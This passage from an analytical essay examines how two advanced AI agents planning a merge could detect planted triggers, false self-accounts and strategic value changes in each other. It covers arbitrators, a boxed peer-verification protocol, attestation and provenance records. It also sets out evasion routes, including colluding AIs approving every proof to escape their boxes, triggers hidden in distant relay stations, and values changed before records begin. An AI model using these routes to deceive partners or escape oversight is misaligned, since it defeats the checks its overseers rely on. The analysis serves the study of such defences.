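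Retraining may also leave the trigger in place, as ordinary safety training did with the sleeper agents. The methods of Goldwasser and colleagues could be used even if B hid its code, because they need only a model's answers. Some of them produce a complete clean model. Others clean one answer at a time, which takes less computation, but the merged agent would have to keep cleaning B's answers for as long as it used them. All of them require the defender to know something about the pattern of correct answers.

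A more familiar defence is to average a model's answers to slight variations of an input. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that this protects against accidental weak spots but not a planted trigger, because whoever planted it can corrupt the answers to all the variations.

B has its own reason to worry about retraining, because A could plant a hidden flaw in B while training it. Goldwasser and colleagues imagine that the US tax authority buys a fraud detector from an outside company. The company could secretly build it so that a tiny change in how someone writes their address gets a fraudulent return approved, and then sell the secret to tax evaders. Keeping the details of B's design private would limit what A could plant, but would also make it harder for A to know whether the training had worked.

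If the retraining does work, it could counter self-deception. Suppose B wrongly believes that it cares equally about paperclips and thumbtacks, and A trains B's planner until it chooses that way. B then really has the values it thought it had. If B had sincerely changed its values beforehand, there would be nothing for the training to correct.

### Asking other agents to judge

A and B could have a more capable judge examine them. Leskelä considers an arbitrator, a system with far more computing power than the agents it examines and probably no goals beyond checking whether they are sincere. If several agents of similar ability build it together, each can be fairly confident that none of the others has secretly biased it. The arbitrator wouldn't punish anyone, so agents that could never agree on a set of laws might still accept it.

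The arbitrator might need to be enormously more capable than B is. Leskelä points out that no human could predict a salamander's next action from a snapshot of its brain, and that researchers still don't understand most of what happens in the nematode *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons. Leskelä therefore expects an arbitrator to rely partly on an agent's origins and history, and on small inconsistencies in its behaviour. The arbitrator would need the history to detect a sincere change, because even a perfect judge can't distinguish two agents in identical states by inspecting them.

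An arbitrator would also need a lot of resources. It would have to keep growing as the agents it judged grew, and it might use more resources than the deals it made possible were worth. Leskelä thinks agents may need it only for a limited period, until they have made most of their valuable commitments. That would spread the resources over many deals, but two agents that meet once and merge would have to supply them all themselves.

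Leskelä suggests a network of trust as an alternative that takes fewer resources. If A trusts a third agent, C, because they share many components, and C trusts B because they have dealt with each other for a long time, then C can vouch for B. C might remember when B wanted only thumbtacks, which no examination of B could reveal. But B could bribe C to keep quiet, and a suitable third agent may not exist.

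*Aligning Artificial Superintelligence via a Multi-Box Protocol* (Negozio, 2025) proposes having AIs check one another while they can't communicate freely. It is meant for a time when people can build several very different superintelligent AIs but can't judge them. Each AI is alone in a "box" and can use a shared interface to submit a proof that it has good values, judge the others' proofs and ask for permission to modify itself. It can't see how the others voted. AIs gain reputation for correct judgements, and one with a high reputation can leave its box if several others with high reputations accept its proof. Any AI caught hiding messages in its submissions is destroyed.

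The protocol looks for the largest group of AIs that usually agree with one another and treats the majority view in that group as the truth, so nobody outside the boxes decides which judgements are correct. Negozio compares this to a professor whose students claim that a flat tyre made them miss an exam. The professor separates them and asks which tyre it was. Students who are telling the truth will agree, while liars who haven't planned for the question probably won't.

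In the mathematical version, an honest AI i makes a mistake on each item with probability ε_i, independently of the others. Two honest AIs agree if both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability

(1 − ε_i)(1 − ε_j) + ε_i ε_j

If two honest AIs each err on 10% of items, they agree on 82% of them. Negozio assumes that any pair with a dishonest member agrees on only 50%. With ten AIs, 200 items and a threshold of about 66% agreement, the proof then guarantees a nearly 99% chance that the protocol identifies exactly the honest ones.

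The protocol depends mainly on the assumption about dishonest AIs, which seems too strong. Two AIs that approve every proof, in the hope that everyone gets out, will agree on every item without communicating. If enough of them do this, they will be the largest consistent group, and the protocol will treat their view as the truth. Very different AIs could also share a blind spot or favor the same convenient falsehood.

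Even if peer checking worked, it would do little against a sincere change of values. Negozio wants the boxed AIs to rewrite their own values until they are good, so a real change counts as success. The method also needs many independent judges, which A and B would have to find or build. Copies of A wouldn't be independent, since they would share A's mistakes.

### Proving which program is running

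An arbitrator or a retrainer achieves nothing if B hands over a substitute program and keeps the real one. In *Proof of Collusion*, Nisan Stiennon suggests that B could rule this out by combining secure enclaves, secure boot and audits of chip factories. A secure enclave is a sealed-off part of a chip that can run a program and sign a statement identifying that program. Secure boot makes a computer check each piece of software before starting it. The audits are necessary because a factory could have altered the chip to sign false statements.

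B could also rebuild itself from scratch on a machine that A watches, hand its resources to the rebuilt version and shut down the old one. A would then know the new B's code because it had watched B load it. This takes much the same technology as joint construction, but leaves A and B as separate agents.

Governments face a related problem when they want to check how other countries use AI. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, concentrate on computing hardware because it is physical, and so easier to control than data or algorithms. They propose installing verification devices in data centres and building a separate data centre, checked by both sides, that can process sensitive information without revealing it. They conclude that countries can't yet verify rules about what data centres compute, but probably could after a few years of serious effort.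 Rules about mobile devices such as weapons would remain much harder to verify.

This is encouraging for A, since advanced AIs could presumably build better hardware than governments can. But Harack and colleagues also discuss how much harder negative claims are to verify. B may be able to prove that a certain program is running on a certain machine. To confirm that no other copy of B is running anywhere, A would have to search everywhere B might have put one.

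Attestation of this kind stops B from submitting a substitute. It has no effect on the three methods of preparation, because the program A correctly identifies may still have a false self-belief, a trigger or newly adopted values.

### Records of earlier values

If B has sincerely changed its values, A can't detect the change by inspecting B as it is now, so A needs evidence from the past, such as a provenance record. At regular intervals, monitors that B doesn't control would take a snapshot of B, encrypt it and publish a fingerprint, a short code calculated from the snapshot. If anyone altered the snapshot later, it would no longer match the fingerprint. Each new fingerprint would depend on the previous one, so nobody could remove an entry from the middle without being detected. B's secrets would stay encrypted until B chose to open the record for a partner.

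Negozio's protocol includes part of this. Whenever a boxed AI submits a proof, outside monitors attach a description of its current hardware and software, and the AI can't edit that description. But a record useful for a merge would have to start long before anyone asked for it.

With such a record, A could bargain with B on the basis of B's original values. In the earlier division of 100 units, a cautious agent raised its share from 33.3 units to 50 by really becoming indifferent to risk. If its partner could see that it used to be cautious, the two could apply the Nash solution to the old utility function, and the agent's share would return to 33.3 units. An agent that expected its partners to ask for records would therefore have no reason to make this change.

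The record could also expose the other methods. A snapshot taken while B was planning might contain the plan, and snapshots from before and after the change would show that someone had edited B's account of its own goals. A trigger in a relay station would be harder to trace, but A might find the instructions B sent there, or at least a gap in B's memory that the earlier snapshot could fill.

A still has to read the snapshots. If B's present network is too tangled to interpret, its old one probably is too. A could run the old version in a sealed environment and offer it choices. The old B might be easier to test if it did not expect an inspection. Even then, A would learn only that B's values had changed, and values can change for innocent reasons.

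It also isn't obvious which snapshot shows B's original values. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* compares a young AI's promises to those people make at age four, which few feel bound to keep as adults. A snapshot from early in B's development might show goals that B outgrew. The most relevant snapshot is the last one from before B had any reason to prepare for inspection, but A may not know when that was.

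B can defeat the scheme by changing before the records begin. Agents that expect partners to demand records would therefore have a reason to change as early as possible, much as in a commitment race. Records would be most useful if someone else, such as the developers who first trained B, started them before B could plan such a change.

### When refusing to open a record looks like guilt

B can refuse to open its record, but refusing may count against it. Miller and colleagues illustrate this with an AI defending a castle. The castle is equally likely to be strong or weak, and only the AI knows which. An attacker that knows the castle is strong leaves it alone, and one that knows it is weak destroys it. An attacker that isn't sure raids the surrounding fields, which does a little damage.

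If everyone knows the AI can lie, the attacker learns nothing from its statements and always raids. If everyone instead knows that the AI can't lie but can stay silent, the AI will say so when the castle is strong. The attacker therefore takes silence to mean that the castle is weak, and destroys it, so the AI can no longer keep a secret by saying nothing. If the AI loses 10 from a raid and 100 from destruction, the honest AI loses 50 on average and the one that can lie loses 10. Honesty is better for this AI only if it loses less than twice as much from destruction as from a raid.

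Economists call this process unravelling. It can happen in stages when there are many degrees of strength. The agents with the best records open them first, which lowers the average quality of those that stay silent. The best of the remaining agents then have a reason to open theirs, and so on until only the worst are left. If this happened before merges, A wouldn't need to force disclosure, because agents with clean records would show them and A could treat the others as suspects.

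Innocent agents without records would suffer, though. Suppose 20 of 100 candidates have prepared and keep their records closed, and 24 of the 80 innocent ones never had a record or have lost it. A then meets 44 silent candidates, of which 20, or about 45%, have prepared. A's suspicion of each silent candidate has more than doubled from 20%, although most of them are innocent.

An innocent agent may also have a record but be afraid to let others inspect it. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) describes two countries close to war over a territory. Only Country 2 knows whether its army is strong or weak. It could prove its strength by letting inspectors in, but they would also learn which of two places is its weak point. Country 1 would launch a sneak attack if it knew the weak point. It wouldn't attack on a guess, because it would lose more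 by attacking the wrong place than it would gain by attacking the right one.

A strong Country 2 therefore keeps the inspectors out. If Country 1 thinks Country 2 is unlikely enough to have a strong army, it makes an offer that only a weak country would accept. Country 2 rejects it, and the two go to war even though both know that proof is available. B could be in a similar position if its record contained its military plans as well as its past values.

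DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution is to make disclosure conditional. Each side submits a program that reveals its private information only if the other side's program will do the same and follow an agreed course of action. Country 2 would disclose its information only if Country 1 had bound itself not to attack the weak point. They proved that agents with such programs can reach any efficient outcome in equilibrium, provided that each agent does at least as well as it would if the others learned everything about one another and then did their best to punish it.

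If two programs each wait to see what the other does, they could wait forever. To prevent this, each program discloses and cooperates unconditionally with a small probability ε, and otherwise simulates the other program to see whether it would cooperate. The programs share a source of random numbers, so two copies make their unconditional moves together. A program can still gain by cheating, but if ε is 1%, it can gain at most about 2% of the largest payoff in the game.

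Reading a program may reveal the private information inside it, so DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that agents send copies of themselves into a secure box. The copies can read each other completely but can report only what the agents have agreed to disclose. If a copy tries to send out anything else, the box deletes everything inside it. Miller and colleagues mention a simpler version, in which AIs submit their code to a program that reveals only their utility functions.

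Conditional disclosure removes a good excuse for keeping a record closed, so the remaining refusals are more suspicious, but it doesn't make the record complete. DiGiovanni and Clifton assume that an agent can stay silent but can't make false disclosures about itself. If B believes a false account of itself, or has sincerely changed its values, it may disclose everything it has and still mislead A.

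### Terms that give a front less to gain

A could also stop using B's declared values to decide how much B gets. The two might fix their shares by what each brings to the merger, or agree on half each. They need to fix shares of resources rather than weights in the merged utility function, because a weight of one half can still be worth more to B if B comes to care twice as intensely about every thumbtack. If the merged agent spends 50 of 100 units on whatever B has asked for, B gains nothing by asking for something it doesn't want.

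For this to work fully, A also has to accept partners regardless of what they value. If A prefers partners that like paperclips, B still has a reason to start liking paperclips. If strength decides the shares, B may also start exaggerating its strength.

With fixed shares, the agents lose some of what they could gain from a merge. Suppose 50 of the 100 units are iron, each of which makes 3 paperclips or 1 thumbtack, and the other 50 are brass, each of which makes 1 paperclip or 3 thumbtacks. If A and B each get half of the iron and half of the brass, A can make 100 paperclips and B can make 100 thumbtacks. A merged agent that used all the iron for paperclips and all the brass for thumbtacks would make 150 of each, so fixed shares reduce output by a third.

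The merged agent could swap A's brass for B's iron and recover the loss. But it would have to know how much each side wanted each metal, and B could again profit by misrepresenting this. Armstrong's suspicion that larger gains from trade leave more room for lying seems to apply here too.

A lottery over the two goals is just as hard to exploit, and A and B can run one without a third party. Each secretly picks a digit from 0 to 9 and seals its choice. They then open both, add the digits and keep only the last digit of the sum. If it is below 5, A's goal wins, and otherwise B's does. As long as one side picks at random, all ten results are equally likely whatever the other side picked. The winner uses all 100 units to make 200 of its items, so each side gets 100 items on average, the same as with fixed shares, but has a 50% chance of getting none.

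The most cautious option is to divide the resources instead of merging. In one version of the treaty discussed alongside *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control*, the AI that enforces the division has a robotic police force to deal with violations. A no longer has to know exactly what B wants, because B's values control only B's share. A still has to worry that B will attack or use its share in a way A can't stand.

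Division also brings back the costs of trade that made merging attractive to Dai, since separate agents keep incurring them and a merged agent incurs them only once. *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* treats cheap coordination as one of the main advantages AIs are likely to have over humans, and A and B would give up part of that advantage.

### How reliable the safeguards have to be

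Whether A should take the risk of merging depends on how much it stands to gain and lose. Suppose a fraction q of candidates have triggers, an inspection catches a fraction c of these, and it never raises a false alarm. A merges with every candidate that passes. Let G be A's gain from a good merge and L its loss from a bad one, both compared with not merging. Merging pays on average if

(1 − q)G > q(1 − c)L, or L/G < (1 − q) / (q(1 − c))

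Suppose 20% of candidates have triggers (q = 0.2) and A's inspection catches 90% of those (c = 0.9). Of every 100 candidates, 80 have no trigger and pass, 18 have triggers that A finds, and 2 have triggers that A misses. A makes 40 good merges for each bad one, so merging is worthwhile only if the loss from a bad merge is less than 40 times the gain from a good one. If the inspection catches 99% of triggers, the limit rises to 400 times.

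| Share of triggers caught (c) | Bad merges per 100 candidates | Merging pays if the loss is less than |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no inspection) | 20 | 4 times the gain |
| 50% | 10 | 8 times the gain |
| 90% | 2 | 40 times the gain |
| 99% | 0.2 | 400 times the gain |

False alarms change the limit less than missed triggers do. If the 90% inspection also rejected a fifth of innocent candidates, the limit would fall only from 40 to 32, but A would lose 16 good merges per 100 candidates.

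In the example with iron and brass, A gets 100 paperclips by dividing the resources and 150 by merging. If a trigger would leave A with nothing, A risks losing 100 paperclips to gain 50, a ratio of 2. Merging would then be worthwhile even without an inspection. But if A gained only one paperclip by merging, the ratio would be 100, and the inspection would have to catch more than 96% of triggers. The ratio could also be much higher if the merged agent would do things A hates once its trigger fired.

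If partners learn that A doesn't inspect them, more of them will set triggers and the fraction q will rise. With a ratio of 2, uninspected merges stop being worthwhile once q reaches one third. Unless this is its last merge, A therefore has to inspect, partly to deter future partners from setting triggers.

Combining procedures helps if they fail for different reasons. Two independent checks that each catch 90% of triggers together catch 99%, which raises the limit from 40 to 400. But suppose a tenth of all triggers are in places neither check covers, such as distant relay stations, and each check catches 90% of the rest. Together they miss 10.9% of triggers, and the limit drops to about 37. A would gain more from a search of B's surroundings, or a record of what B had done there, than from a third examination of B's code.

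| Procedure | False self-belief | Hidden trigger | Sincere change | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint construction | Keeps B's real ranking out if the builders use written functions, but builds in the front | Stops triggers in the old code, but not those outside it | No effect | Hidden copies, hidden resources and cheating at the handover |
| Retraining by the partner | May turn it into a sincere change | May remove triggers inside B | No effect | The trainer could plant a trigger of its own |
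| Arbitrator or trusted third agent | May detect it | May detect it | Detects it only with evidence from B's past | Cost, bribery, or no third agent to ask |
| Peer verification | May detect it | May detect it | No effect | Dishonest judges can agree without communicating |
| Hardware attestation | No effect | No effect | No effect | Stops only substitute programs, and can't rule out other copies |
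| Provenance record | Can show the earlier self-account | Can show B setting the trigger | Can show the original values | Misses changes made before the record began |
| Conditional disclosure | Helps only by opening records | Helps only by opening records | Helps only by opening records | Assumes that disclosures can't mislead |
| Fixed shares or a lottery | Removes most of the gain | A trigger can still seize the other side's share | Removes most of the gain | Wasted resources, and exaggerated strength if strength sets the shares |
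| Dividing resources | Little to gain | Affects only B's share, if the treaty holds | Little to gain | Permanent costs of trade and enforcement |
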